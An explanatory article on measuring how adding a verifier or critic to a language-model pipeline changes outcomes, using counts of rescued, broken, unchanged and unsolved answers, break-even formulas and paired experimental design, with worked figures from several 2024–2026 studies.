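# Measuring how a verifier changes outcomes: rescued, broken, unchanged and unsolved answers

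## The four outcomes of adding a checker

A large language model can give a wrong answer that looks just like a right one, so developers often add a checker, a step that examines the answer before anyone uses it. Researchers also call this step a verifier, a critic or a reviewer. The model or agent that produces the first answer is the solver. The solver and the checker may be the same model given different instructions.

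To find out whether a checker is worth having, developers run the same questions through a baseline pipeline, which has no checker, and a checked pipeline, which is the same system with the checker added. They usually publish only the change in accuracy, which is the share of answers that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. A gain of five points could mean five repairs per hundred questions and no damage, or twenty-five repairs and twenty ruined answers. People running a hospital or a bank would probably judge those two results differently.

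### What checkers do

The simplest checker returns only a verdict. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a language model that reads the record of a coding agent's attempt at a software issue, writes out its reasoning, and judges whether the agent resolved the issue. The verdict changes the answer a user gets only if the pipeline acts on it, for example by discarding the attempt and requesting another. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, treats a bare verdict as a classification problem, with false-positive and false-negative rates, because the check produces only a label.

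Other checkers trigger a revision. In *BiVerify*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one for competition mathematics. It tests the final answer against the conditions in the problem, then checks the reasoning claim by claim. When a test fails, the system uses the evidence to revise either the solution or the test. It repeats this until the same solution passes both tests or the budget runs out.

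A checker can also choose among candidates. The solver writes several answers, the checker scores them, and the pipeline returns the best-scoring one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that such selection raised accuracy by 18.5 points on AIME and 21.3 points on HMMT, two American mathematics competitions. Selection can repair a wrong answer only if at least one candidate is right.

A checker can intervene while a long-running agent is still working. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) paired coding agents with a critic model that comments every five or ten steps. The critic points out errors and suggests a direction, but the agent decides every concrete action. The critic never sees a finished first answer, so the comparison is between a whole run with the critic and a whole run without it.

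### One question, four outcomes

Scoring needs a success rule, a fixed test that marks every final output right or wrong. If the question is how many minutes a train takes when it leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15, an output is right if it matches the answer, 95. For code, the rule is usually a set of tests. Gandhi and colleagues count an issue as resolved only if the agent's patch passes hidden tests for the reported bug and other hidden tests that check that unrelated code still works. The rule has to be the same for both pipelines.

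Suppose a question asks how many minutes pass between 9:40 and 11:15. The correct answer is 95, but a solver that subtracts 940 from 1115 gets 175. If the checker catches the mistake and the checked pipeline returns 95, the answer is rescued. If the solver answers 95 but the checker makes the same mistake and changes it to 175, the answer is broken. In the other two cases, the checker makes no difference to the score. The answer is unchanged if it is right with and without the checker, and unsolved if it is wrong both times.

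| | Checked pipeline right | Checked pipeline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline pipeline right** | right both ways | broken |
| **Baseline pipeline wrong** | rescued | wrong both ways |

Every question lands in exactly one cell. The fraction that lands in the bottom right cell is the unsolved share.

In the two cells where the score stays the same, the answer may still have changed. Outcome agreement means that both pipelines succeed or both fail. Answer agreement is stricter and requires both to give the same answer. If the solver gives 175 and the checked pipeline returns 105, and both are wrong, the outcomes agree but the answers don't. The checker may even have found the error, but it replaced one wrong answer with another, which is a miscorrection. Successful answers can also differ in code, since two quite different patches can pass the same tests.

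### From four counts to one change in accuracy

Let *a* be the number of questions right both ways, *b* the broken ones, *r* the rescued ones, *u* those wrong both ways, and *N* the total. The baseline pipeline gets *a* + *b* questions right. The checked pipeline gets *a* + *r* right. Subtract one from the other and *a* cancels:

change in accuracy = (*r* − *b*) / *N*

This quantity is the net effect. It comes from counting alone, so it is exact for any set of questions scored with both pipelines. The four counts determine the change in accuracy, but different counts can produce the same change.

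Reitich uses a result that Huang and colleagues published in 2024 to show that totals alone may not determine how many answers were rescued or broken. GPT-4 had 191 of 200 school mathematics problems right, and after it reviewed its own answers it had 183 right. The review therefore broke eight more answers than it rescued. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so it rescued between 0 and 9 answers and broke between 8 and 17. Sometimes the design of the pipeline makes the exact counts clear. In a second procedure, Huang and colleagues let the model revise only the answers they already knew to be wrong, and the score rose from 191 to 195. This procedure could not break any correct answers, so it rescued exactly four.

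The same calculation applies to newer results. Gandhi and colleagues report that a strong critic, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the share of issues that the agent model Qwen3-32B resolved from 8.8% to 26.8% on a benchmark of 500 issues. The agent resolved 44 issues without the critic and 134 with it. The critic could have rescued anywhere from 90 issues, if it broke none, to 134, if it broke all 44 of the agent's original successes. It is hard to believe that it broke all 44, but the two percentages alone don't rule it out.

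### Rescue rate and break rate

Raw counts are awkward to compare across experiments, because a checker can rescue only what was wrong and break only what was right. Each count therefore gets its own denominator:

rescue rate = *r* / (*r* + *u*), the share of wrong baseline answers that come out right

break rate = *b* / (*a* + *b*), the share of right baseline answers that come out wrong

The two rates don't add up to anything meaningful, and subtracting one from the other doesn't give the change in accuracy. To get back to the net effect, weight each rate by the size of the group it applies to. With *A* for baseline accuracy:

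change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × rescue rate − *A* × break rate

### Two Llama models

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, collected these counts for open-weight models that check their own answers. Each model answers a question, then receives the question again with its previous answer and an instruction to reconsider. It gets no new information from outside.

One of the models is Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The questions are the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers.

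| | Right after review | Wrong after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 186 | 44 (broken) | 230 |
| **Wrong at first** | 381 (rescued) | 708 | 1,089 |
| **Total** | 567 | 752 | 1,319 |

The review raised accuracy from 230 out of 1,319 (17.4%) to 567 out of 1,319 (43.0%). The gain of 25.5 points, (381 − 44) / 1,319, combines 381 rescued answers with 44 broken ones. The review rescued 35.0% of the 1,089 answers that were wrong at baseline and broke 19.1% of the 230 that were right. The unsolved share, the problems answered wrongly both before and after the review, is 53.7% of the total.

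Those 708 problems are also where answer agreement and outcome agreement differ. The outcomes agree on 894 problems (186 plus 708), or 68%. The other 425 changed from wrong to right or right to wrong. In a separate diagnostic on the same model and task, with somewhat different rules for reading the output, Zhang counted 731 cases in which the review called for a change of answer. If the two sets of records roughly match, about 300 of these changes did not affect the score. Since each problem has one right number, nearly all of those answers must have been wrong before and after. Some changes may have repeated the old number, but the rest were miscorrections, so answer agreement could be as low as 45%.

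The starting accuracy of 17.4% looks suspiciously low. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S²R*, measured 84.4% for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K when they asked it to reason step by step, and Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, measured 81.6% on a sample of the problems with a standard prompt. The low start is therefore largely due to how the first answer was prompted and read. The model could probably have solved many of the 381 rescued problems the first time with a better prompt. The counts describe this pipeline fairly, but they are weak evidence that self-review would add 25 points in other settings.

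On BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, the review rescued 122 of the larger Llama-3.1-70B's answers and broke 159. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.2%, which hides the fact that the model repaired 122 of its 349 errors. That is a rescue rate of 35.0%, the same as the small model's on GSM8K.

| | Right both ways | Broken | Rescued | Wrong both ways | Change in accuracy | Rescue rate | Break rate |
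|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 186 | 44 | 381 | 708 | +25.5 points | 35.0% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 2,762 | 159 | 122 | 227 | −1.1 points | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| BiVerify, competition mathematics | 521 | 22 | 261 | 386 | +20.1 points | 40.3% | 4.1% |

The larger model's review rescued just as large a share of wrong answers as the smaller model's and broke a much smaller share of right ones, but it still lowered accuracy because the larger model had far more right answers than wrong ones. Rescuing 35.0% of its 349 wrong answers added 3.7 points of accuracy, while breaking 5.4% of its 2,921 right answers removed 4.9 points. The smaller model had 1,089 wrong answers and only 230 right ones. The point at which a checker breaks even therefore depends on the solver's baseline accuracy, and a more accurate solver is harder to improve.

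BoolQ also differs from GSM8K in allowing only "yes" and "no" as answers, so two wrong answers to the same question must match unless one of the outputs was unreadable (which Zhang scores as wrong). On such a task, outcome agreement and answer agreement are nearly the same, and miscorrections almost never occur.

The third row of the table comes from Zou and colleagues, who ran seven newer model settings on 170 competition problems, for 1,190 cases in all. They also ran two earlier checkers, ProgCo and ProgCo-Py, on the same first answers. ProgCo broke 20 right answers, ProgCo-Py 23 and BiVerify 22, but they rescued 61, 79 and 261 wrong ones respectively. BiVerify's lead therefore comes entirely from rescuing more wrong answers, which accuracy figures alone would not show.

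### Other names for the same quantities

These outcomes have no standard names, and authors keep inventing new pairs of terms. Reitich points to Liu and Meng (2026), who independently defined an Error Correction Rate and an Error Introduction Rate that match his correction and corruption rates exactly. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports a retention rate, which is the share of right answers that stay right, so a retention rate of 0.978 is a break rate of 2.2%. Another pair is "rescue and regression". The word "regression" comes from software testing, where it means something that worked before a change and fails after it.

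Most of these differences are harmless, except that *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) divides both counts by all problems.

| Source | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | recovery rate | harm rate | answers wrong / right at first |
| Reitich | correction rate | corruption rate | answers wrong / right at first |
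| Liu and Meng | Error Correction Rate | Error Introduction Rate | answers wrong / right at first |
| Zou and colleagues | correction rate | damage rate | answers wrong / right at first |
| Ma and colleagues | Incorrect to Correct Rate | Correct to Incorrect Rate | answers wrong / right at first |
| Tie and colleagues | Correction Rate | Misjudgment Rate | answers wrong / right at first |
| *Reflection or Re-Generation?* | recovery rate | retention rate (1 minus the break rate) | answers wrong / right at first |
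| Kumar and colleagues | incorrect-to-correct fraction | correct-to-incorrect fraction | all problems |

Tie and colleagues define "misjudgment rate" as the share of right answers that end up wrong, which is the break rate. The name is the most misleading in the list because it sounds like the share of right answers that a checker wrongly rejects. The two rates can differ, since a rejected answer stays right if the solver keeps it.

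Differences in denominator can mislead readers more than differences in name. Kumar and colleagues report that a base model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it tried to correct itself, with 4.6% of problems going from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong. Those last two figures are shares of all problems. The break rate counts only the 52.6% that were right at first, so it is 15.8 / 52.6, or 30.0%. This is higher than Llama-3.1-8B's break rate of 19.1%, although the unconverted 15.8% is lower. The rescue rate is similarly 4.6 / 47.4, or 9.7%.

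## Setting up a comparison that fills the table correctly

A rescued answer doesn't prove that the verifier helped, because the solver might have got the question right on a second try anyway. How much this matters depends mostly on whether both pipelines start from the same draft.

### One draft or two runs

In a shared draft design, the solver answers each question once, and that answer is both the baseline output and what the checker examines. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) compared three reviewers this way. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems once each and got 52 right. Each reviewer then examined the same 100 solutions. If a reviewer rejected a solution, the solver revised it once in response to a critique; otherwise the solution was kept unchanged.

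The advantage is easiest to see with a useless reviewer. Llama-3.1-8B rejected two solutions, and neither final answer changed, so the rescued and broken cells are correctly empty. If the solver had started again for the checked pipeline, some answers would almost certainly have switched between right and wrong by chance, and the table would have included rescues that the reviewer didn't cause.

A shared draft also allows a case-by-case comparison of two checking steps. Reitich took 357 programs that had already passed their tests and had Llama 3.2 revise each one twice, once from the program alone and once with extra material from another model, Mistral. Revision broke 28 programs without the extra material and 100 with it. Seventeen programs broke both times, 83 only with the extra material, and 11 only without it. The experiment could not find any rescues because all 357 programs were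 correct at the start.

Checkers that choose among several candidates can also share a draft. Reitich treats the first candidate as the baseline answer and compares it with the one the judge selects. The developer has to choose the baseline before scoring, because if it were the best candidate in each set, the judge could never rescue an answer.

Some checkers intervene before a draft is finished, so the runs with and without the checker can't share one. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a critic that watches an agent work and predicts whether it will fail. If the predicted risk is high enough, the system either undoes the agent's last action or adds a warning to its context. They ran each task with and without the critic from the same starting conditions. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, one such pair of runs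 with the model Qwen-3-8B produced 11 broken answers and 7 rescued ones.

Some of those 18 changes might have happened without a critic. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same software issue, with identical settings and random sampling turned off. The runs matched for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They then looked in different places, and only the second run fixed the issue. If a checker that gave no feedback had been attached to the second run, the table would show a rescued answer.

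### Branching a long run

Gandhi and colleagues reduce this problem in *Steer, Don't Solve* by giving both runs a common beginning. Their critic first comments after step *k*, which is 5 or 10. Until then it has done nothing, so the run with the critic can reuse the first *k* steps of the run without it. The procedure is:

1. Run the agent alone to the end and score the result.
2. Return to the state after step *k*, with the same files and the same conversation.
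3. Add the critic's first comment and let the agent continue, with a new comment every *k* steps.
4. Score this second ending by the same tests.

Gandhi and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads lines 50–100 of a file in one run and lines 100–150 in another. Such a difference can change the rest of the run, but it can't occur before the critic intervenes if the two runs share a prefix up to that point.

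Branching at step *k* postpones the solver's own variation but doesn't remove it. An agent that continued twice from that step, with no critic either time, would probably take two different paths. Five steps are also few compared with the limit of 150, although the two Qwen agents averaged only 25 and 17 steps with Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic.

The best place to branch is just before the checker first acts. For a critic with a fixed schedule, that point is known in advance. The critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested can intervene at any time, and on HotpotQA every broken answer came from an intervention in the agent's first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In those cases, branching at the first intervention would have given both runs something close to a shared draft. A task on which the critic never intervened also could not have counted as rescued or broken,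 since there would have been only one run.

### What has to stay the same

Reitich sets four conditions for a valid comparison, which he calls a paired audit.

Both pipelines must run on the same tasks, because the table sorts each question by its outcomes under both. Accuracy figures from two different samples of questions can be compared, but they can't be used to fill the table. Zhang checks the pairing by matching question identifiers, reference answers and first answers across the files from both stages.

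The outputs with and without the intervention must be scored by the same success rule. In an example from Vasudev and colleagues, an agent was asked whether John Updike and Tom Clancy both published more than 15 bestselling novels, and on its own it correctly answered yes. After one intervention, it returned a line of code that compared two numbers, and the scorer marked it wrong. Under that rule the answer counts as broken, even though the reasoning was correct. A developer could reasonably choose a more lenient rule, but would then have to rescore the baseline outputs with it too.

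A comparison must fully specify the checking step. Reitich includes the model, the instruction, the sampling settings and the required output format, and treats the resulting rates as specific to the information the step receives. The order of that information can also matter. In one experiment, a judge chose among four candidate answers to each of 200 school mathematics problems. The judge chose the baseline answer 79% of the time when it was listed first, but 28% of the time when Reitich shuffled the same candidates. Shuffling also raised the estimated rescue rate from 25.5% to 34.9% and the estimated break rate from 1.7% to 8.4%. The specification should also include how often a critic comments. Gandhi and colleagues' main results give the better of *k* = 5 and *k* = 10 for each pairing, which may slightly overstate the critic's benefit. Their significance tests all use *k* = 5.

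Finally, both measurements must score the system's output. Studies of checkers that only return verdicts usually fail this condition.

### Why verdicts alone don't fill the table

The most successful reviewer in Tanveer's experiment was gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized open-weight model from OpenAI. Its verdicts on the 100 solutions were:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft right** | 51 | 1 |
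| **Draft wrong** | 21 | 27 |

The columns of this table show whether the checker accepts or rejects the draft. They don't show whether the final answer is right, so this is not the table of four outcomes, although it looks similar. The counts give a false-reject rate, the share of right drafts that the checker rejects (1 of 52, or 2%), and a false-accept rate, the share of wrong drafts that it accepts (21 of 48, or 44%).

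The reviewer rejected 27 wrong answers and one right answer. After revision, 12 of the 27 wrong answers were right and the right answer was still right, so accuracy rose by 12 points. These outcomes could not have been predicted from the verdicts alone. Counting all 27 rejected errors as rescues and the one false flag as a break would give a rise of 26 points.

To fill the table using a checker that only gives verdicts, a developer has to decide what the pipeline does after a rejection and then score the final answers. Reitich uses a step called verify-and-fix, in which a model keeps an answer it accepts and replaces one it judges wrong.

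Another option is to withhold rejected answers. The success rule then has to cover blanks. If a blank counts as wrong, this checker can't rescue anything, and every correct answer it rejects counts as broken. Withholding a wrong answer may still be very useful to the person who would have relied on it, but a table of right and wrong outputs doesn't show that benefit, so it needs a separate count.

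### Empty, unreadable and cut-off outputs

Language models sometimes return nothing, or text with no extractable answer. Zhang keeps these cases in the total and marks them wrong. This is the right default for final outputs, because a user who gets no answer has not been helped.

Dropping unanswered questions can even reverse a result. Vasudev and colleagues found that their critic raised the share of HotpotQA questions that the model MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered from 3.3% to 46.1%, largely because repeated interventions used up the agent's steps. The model's success rate fell from 64% to an average of about 37% across the four versions of the intervention. If the unanswered questions were excluded, the success rate would be roughly 66% without the critic and 68% with it, and the critic would appear slightly helpful.

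When a verdict is missing, the draft still exists, so the pipeline needs a default, usually to keep the draft. The experiment should use the same default as the deployed system. Tanveer counts an empty or unreadable review as an acceptance and flags it in the records. In a first run, a provider's rate limit cut off 29% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews. Tanveer then shortened the input and regenerated all the reviews for all three reviewers to keep the comparison fair. After this, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were still unreadable and counted as acceptances. Its 44% false-accept rate therefore probably overstates how often the model itself judges wrong drafts to be correct, though the rate is accurate for this pipeline.

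Defaults in the instructions or software can also make the table misleading. When Zhang had OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, review its own answers to the 1,319 GSM8K problems, it had 533 right before and 533 right after, with no rescued and no broken answers. Zhang told it to treat the previous answer as the default and to reply KEEP or CHANGE. The records contain 869 explicit KEEP decisions and another 432 that the pipeline assigned by default. In the remaining 18 cases, the pipeline used the second answer directly. For about a third of the problems, then, the answer stayed the same because of a software rule rather than a decision the model stated, so the table alone doesn't show that the model is consistent or that it never finds its own mistakes.

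The same kind of rule makes it important to score the answer the pipeline returns, not the one the checker wrote. For Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, Zhang measured 37.1% accuracy after applying the KEEP/CHANGE rule, but 0.0% when scoring the checker's own candidate answers. The model initially had about 500 problems right, and scoring the checker's answers would have counted nearly all of them as broken.

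Cut-off reasoning is harder to notice, because the output may still contain a readable answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, went from 1,220 right answers on GSM8K to 1,216 after revising its answers, with 27 rescued and 31 broken. The experiment limited the reasoning to 1,024 tokens and then prompted the model for a short final answer. The limit cut off 650 first attempts and 546 revisions, but only two first answers and four revised answers were unreadable.

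The pipeline's output did change in those 58 cases, but the changes may have little to do with reviewing. A rescue could simply be a problem on which the second attempt had room to finish, so Zhang warns against reading the 58 as changes between completed lines of reasoning. Anyone with the records could split the table by whether either attempt hit the limit, and rerun the affected cases with a higher limit.

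### When a paper gives only totals

When both accuracy figures come from the same questions, they limit what the four cells can contain, even without results for individual questions.

Let *R*₀ and *W*₀ be the numbers of right and wrong answers in the baseline pipeline, and *R*₁ the number of right answers in the checked pipeline. Every rescued answer was wrong at first and right in the end, so there can't be more of them than *W*₀ or *R*₁. If accuracy rose, there must be at least enough to account for the rise. So:

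max(0, *R*₁ − *R*₀) ≤ rescued ≤ min(*W*₀, *R*₁)

broken = rescued − (*R*₁ − *R*₀)

Dividing the bounds by the number of questions turns them into shares. If *A*₀ is the accuracy without the verifier and *A*₁ is the accuracy with it, the rescued share lies between max(0, *A*₁ − *A*₀) and min(1 − *A*₀, *A*₁).

The distance between the lower and upper bound equals the smallest of the four totals: right before, wrong before, right after and wrong after. The totals are therefore most informative when one pipeline gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the totals alone are consistent with anywhere from 337 to 567 rescued answers, and the actual number was 381.

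Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had GPT-4 review its own answers on three sets of questions. The first answer served as the baseline, so this was a shared draft design. The formula extends Reitich's bounds for one review on GSM8K to the other ordinary reviews:

| GPT-4 reviewing its own answers | Questions | Right before | Right after | Rescued | Broken |
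|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one review | 200 | 191 | 183 | 0–9 | 8–17 |
| GSM8K, two reviews | 200 | 191 | 178 | 0–9 | 13–22 |
| CommonSenseQA, one review | 200 | 164 | 159 | 0–36 | 5–41 |
| HotpotQA, one review | 100 | 49 | 49 | 0–49 | 0–49 |
| GSM8K, reviewing only wrong answers | 200 | 191 | 195 | 4 | 0 |

The HotpotQA totals are the least informative. Accuracy did not change, which would happen whether the review did nothing or rescued 49 answers and broke 49 others.

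When the totals don't show how many answers were rescued or broken, knowing how the pipeline works can help determine the numbers. In the guided procedure, GPT-4 revised only answers known to be wrong, so it could not break any correct ones. The increase in correct answers therefore equals the number rescued, which was 7 of 36 wrong answers on CommonSenseQA and 10 of 51 on HotpotQA.

We can also use these counts to estimate where the ordinary reviews fell within their ranges. If GPT-4 handled wrong answers in much the same way under both procedures, one ordinary review on HotpotQA probably rescued about ten answers at most, and so broke about as many correct ones. This is a rough guess because the model's outputs varied randomly and the guided procedure allowed up to two reviews.

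The share of answers that stayed the same is also useful. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of GSM8K problems over two reviews, while its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. At most 25.3% of the answers changed, and the broken share exceeded the rescued share by 1.2 points. The rescued share can therefore be no more than about 12%, compared with a maximum of 24% if we knew only the accuracy figures.

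### What to log

Nobody needs to calculate bounds if the developer records each case. These fields are enough to fill the table and to investigate it later:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Task | An identifier, and the reference answer or version of the tests |
| Draft | The full text and the extracted answer; for a long run, the steps up to the branch |
| Verdict | Accept, reject or none, and whether a default supplied it |
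| Critique | The full text, and the information that the checker received |
| Revision | The full text, the extracted answer, and the answer that the pipeline returned |
| Both scores | Right or wrong under the same rule, with unreadable and cut-off outputs marked |
| Cost | Tokens or money, separately for solver and checker |

The record of each case should include the number of tokens used, because checking an answer can take more tokens than producing it. In Tanveer's experiment, the average problem took 668 tokens without a reviewer and 3,511 with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer. Tanveer also stored the prompts, exact model versions, temperature and random seeds for the experiment as a whole.

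Keeping the full text after scoring is worthwhile because a later reader may find a fault in how the software extracted answers or applied a default. Zhang's study covers 82 model-task combinations, but paired records that allowed a full recount were available for only two, OLMo-3-7B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K.

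## From counts to rates: when a checker breaks even

When Llama-3.1-70B reviewed its own BoolQ answers, accuracy fell even though the model rescued 35% of the wrong answers and broke only 5% of the right ones. The rescue rate it needed to break even can be calculated from the formula for the change in accuracy.

With *p* for baseline accuracy, *r* for the rescue rate and *b* for the break rate (no longer the raw counts), that formula is:

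net effect = (1 − *p*)*r* − *pb*

The checker breaks even when the two terms are equal. Dividing both by 1 − *p* gives the rescue rate it needs:

break-even rescue rate = *b* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The multiplier *p* / (1 − *p*) is the number of right baseline answers for each wrong one. As Reitich points out, it rises steeply at high accuracy, from 3 at 75% to 19 at 95%.

| Baseline accuracy | Multiplier | Rescue rate needed if the break rate is 2% | Highest break rate that rescues can offset |
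|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2% | 100% |
| 75% | 3 | 6% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 18% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 19 | 38% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 198% (impossible) | 1.0% |

The last column follows because a checker can't rescue more than 100% of the wrong answers. At 95% accuracy, a checker that breaks more than one right answer in 19 will lower accuracy even if it repairs every mistake. Llama-3.1-70B had about 8.4 right answers for each wrong one on BoolQ, so with a break rate of 5.4%, its review needed to rescue 45.6% of the errors to break even, but it rescued only 35.0%.

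A developer can also use the formula to decide what to improve. At 95% accuracy, cutting the break rate by one percentage point adds 0.95 points of accuracy, while raising the rescue rate by one point adds 0.05. *HalluPrism* (2026), which deals with interventions on multimodal models, proves more generally that whenever baseline accuracy is above 50%, cutting the break rate by one point adds more accuracy than raising the rescue rate by one point. But a checker that already breaks almost nothing has little room to lower its break rate.

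### Two models with their roles reversed

Reitich generated 500 arithmetic problems and had two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, solve each one alone. Each model then solved the same problems again with the other's worked solution in its prompt.

| | Mistral's solution given to Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2's solution given to Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Rescued | 32 of 81 (39.5%) | 263 of 327 (80.4%) |
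| Broken | 114 of 419 (27.2%) | 10 of 173 (5.8%) |
| Rescue rate needed | 140.7% | 3.1% |
| Final accuracy | 67.4% | 85.2% |

Llama 3.2 started with only 81 wrong answers, and Mistral's solutions broke 114 of its right ones. Rescuing all 81 would still have left Llama 3.2 with 33 fewer right answers, so the rescue rate needed to break even exceeds 100%. In the other direction, Mistral started with 327 wrong answers and lost only 10 right ones, so rescuing 11 of the 327 would have raised its score.

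The difference in baseline accuracy is only part of the explanation, because the rates changed too. With the rates in the first column, the checker would break even at a baseline accuracy of 59%, and with those in the second, at 93%. If the second pair of rates had applied to a solver as accurate as Llama 3.2, accuracy would have risen by about 8 points. This is a hypothetical calculation, and measured rates may not carry over to another solver or set of tasks.

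In this experiment, the receiving model solved the problem again with a worked solution in view. Reitich did not ask it to critique or verify that solution. Mistral's final accuracy of 85.2% is close to the 83.8% that Llama 3.2 reached alone, so Mistral may simply have copied many of Llama's answers. The example shows how rescued and broken answers combine into a net change, but it is poor evidence of how well either model would review the other's work.

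### The minimum failure rate

A developer who has already measured a checker's two rates may want to know which tasks are hard enough for it. Solving the same condition for the failure rate, 1 − *p*, gives:

minimum failure rate = *b* / (*r* + *b*)

For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ the minimum is 13.5%, but the model failed on only 10.7% of the questions. The rule also applies when whole answers aren't marked right or wrong. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) derives the same threshold for financial questions by counting the facts that a complete answer must state, and *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) uses an equivalent condition for a system that corrects a robot's actions.

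Vasudev and colleagues used the minimum failure rate as their test for whether a critic should interrupt an agent. Their critic, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, was good at predicting failure. Its AUROC was 0.94, so it would rank a randomly chosen failing case above a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. They tried it with three agents on HotpotQA, on 30 tasks from GAIA, which call for web browsing and other tools, and on 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld. Each cell below gives the agent's failure rate without the critic, then the range of changes in success rate, in percentage points, across four versions of the intervention.

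| Agent | HotpotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43.0%; −7.3 to −2.3 | 81.1%; −10.0 to −4.4 | 94.2%; +1.1 to +2.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 29.7%; −3.6 to 0.0 | 65.6%; −11.1 to −3.3 | 85.3%; −1.3 to +1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36.0%; −29.3 to −25.5 | 53.3%; −34.5 to −30.0 | 83.9%; −0.8 to +0.5 |

The critic never raised the success rate on HotpotQA or GAIA. On ALFWorld, it slightly helped Qwen-3-8B, which nearly always failed, and made little difference to the other two agents.

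To explain the differences between agents, Vasudev and colleagues pooled counts from HotpotQA and GAIA:

| Agent | Rescued | Broken | Minimum failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 58 of 234 (24.8%) | 13 of 89 (14.6%) | 37% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 66 of 387 (17.1%) | 31 of 142 (21.8%) | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 61 of 512 (11.9%) | 62 of 178 (34.8%) | 75% |

These counts don't fit the accuracy figures. GLM-4.7 and Qwen-3-8B both failed on GAIA more often than the minimum above which the critic should help, but it hurt both. GLM-4.7 has 45 more rescues than breaks in the pooled counts, yet its success rate did not rise on either benchmark. Baseline failures make up 74% of MiniMax's counts, although it failed on only 36% of HotpotQA and 53% of GAIA. Vasudev and colleagues quote 7.3 broken tasks for each rescued one with MiniMax, but the ratio in the counts is 62 to 61. The pooled counts probably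 cover a different mix of runs. They may still rank the agents correctly by how badly an interruption disturbs them, but the three minimums are too unreliable for a deployment decision.

In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time without the critic. The critic rescued about 12% of the failures and broke about 56% of the successes. At those rates, the minimum failure rate for the critic to help is 82%, so the rule predicted a gain of about 4.7 points. On all 202 tasks, the gain was at most 2.8 points. The critic helped even though the pilot's break rate was nearly five times its rescue rate, because there were about eight failures for every success. But the pilot had only about five successes, so the estimated break rate depends on very few cases. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks and deploying the critic only if the failure rate exceeds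 the minimum by a safety margin.

The paper also estimates how much a perfect critic could add by intervening only in runs that would fail without it. Such a critic breaks nothing, so its net effect is (1 − *p*)*r*. On HotpotQA the gains were 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Dividing these gains by the failure rates gives rescue rates of about 18%, 16% and 11%. Even with perfect knowledge of which runs would fail, this way of intervening would leave more than four-fifths of the failures unrepaired. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained more, at 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points respectively.

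Another comparison suggests that the interruptions themselves caused most of the drop in accuracy. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without interruptions, 51% with the critic in one version of the setup, and 49% when the system interrupted it at random about as often as the critic would have. Interrupting only after the fifth step, with no learned critic, gave 53%.

### How many flags have to be right

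Many pipelines act only on the answers that a checker flags. For the checker to break even, a certain share of those flagged answers must actually be wrong. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) derives this share for a pipeline that replaces every flagged answer with a second attempt.

Let *R* be the share of flagged wrong answers that the second attempt repairs, and *D* the share of flagged right answers that it damages. If a share *q* of the flags are right, the average gain per flag is *qR* − (1 − *q*)*D*. This is positive when:

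*q* > *D* / (*R* + *D*)

The formula looks like the minimum failure rate, but *R* and *D* cover only flagged answers, whereas *r* and *b* cover all of them.

Hegde tested the rule with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model that solved 367 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. A detector looked for signs of error in the model's written reasoning, such as false equations or unexplained numbers. It flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 were right, so 87.6% of the flags were correct. Second attempts corrected 58 of the 473 wrong answers (12.3%) and made 50 of the 67 right answers wrong (74.6%).

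With those rates, break-even was 85.9%. The detector scored 1.7 points above that, and the pipeline gained eight right answers, a change that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.50 in a paired test).

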